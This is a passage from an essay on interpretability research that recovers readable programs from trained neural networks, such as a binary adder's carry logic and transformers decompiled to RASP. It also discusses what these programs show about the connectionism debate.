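Lee and colleagues also found a counting program that got every sampled test right but failed on a list of seven 4s. One of its steps counted the 4s correctly, but the program answered six because seven was never the answer in its training examples and it had no label for seven. Saying what an inner state represents helps here because it lets us distinguish a correct count from a wrong report of it. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

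Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, started from recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, and did not restrict them in this way. Their automatic method recovered working programs for 32 of 62 tasks. One network added binary numbers column by column from the right. Its inner states fell into four tight clusters, which the method treated as the four possible values of two bits. There are 24 ways to match four clusters with 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the method chose the one that gave the shortest program. Its main steps were:

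`next_a = b ^ c ^ d`

`next_b = b+c+d>1`

Here `c` and `d` are the two digits in the current column, and `^` means XOR. `a` is the digit of the answer, and `b` is the carry. This is a ripple-carry adder, so a network trained on sums can learn the same method as a conventional adder, though researchers have mostly found other methods in the networks they have studied.

How the method assigned its labels also matters. If it had swapped 0 and 1 for the carry, the line for `next_a` would have needed an extra "not". Brevity is a good reason to prefer one label over another, but it isn't obviously what makes a state represent a carry rather than the absence of one.

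Michaud and colleagues proved that the recovered program correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. The proof doesn't cover the network, which they tested on batches of 65,536 examples. There are only 1,048,576 pairs, so a computer could test the network on all of them.

A failure to recover a program doesn't show that there is none. The method found no program for addition in bases 3 to 7, though the networks had passed their tests. In general, it failed when noise blurred the clusters or when a network used continuous quantities. It also produced two different programs for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, depending on whether it first simplified the weights. One keeps the five numbers in five variables and adds them. The other has steps such as `next_a = -b+c+190`, and none of its variables simply holds one of the five numbers. Anyone who wants to say what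 the network's states represent has to choose between these descriptions or explain why both are right.

An exact program for an ordinary transformer may be easy to find but too long to be useful. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) proves that any transformer of a common type can be translated exactly into a version of RASP, provided that the operation that rescales its activations can be simplified without changing the transformer's behaviour. For a small network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this translation has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed every part that made little difference to the output, which left three lines.

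They counted a short program as a success if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of sampled inputs. By that standard, they succeeded with networks for all eight algorithmic tasks, and for nine of the 14 artificial languages, on which the networks also worked on longer inputs than those in training. They recovered no programs from networks that failed on longer inputs. One recovered program counts up from one number to another using a table that gives the next number for each number.

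This makes it harder to settle the dispute between Smolensky and his critics by asking whether an exact program exists. A translation with 16 million lines is the network in another notation, so it gives no reason to say that the network merely implements a program. The three-line version is the kind of program Fodor and Pylyshyn need, but it can differ from the network in up to a tenth of cases, and in those cases the network might be doing something else. If removing parts of the program doesn't change its output, the program doesn't need them, but this doesn't show that the remaining variables play the same roles in the network as in the program.

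A recovered program that matches a network only on the tested inputs supports little more than a conclusion about those answers. A lookup table covering the same inputs would match equally well, even though it never computes a carry. The program supports the "mere implementation" reply much more strongly if it matches the network on every input and its variables also change in step with the network's states when researchers intervene.

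Michaud and colleagues' adder would be a good place to try this. In 2 + 3, the carry after the first column is 0. A researcher could move the network's state at that point to the cluster with the same digit and a carry of 1, then let it finish the sum. According to the recovered program, the answer should change from 5 to 7. If it does, and similar changes work for other sums and columns, the network uses that state the way the conventional adder uses its carry wire.
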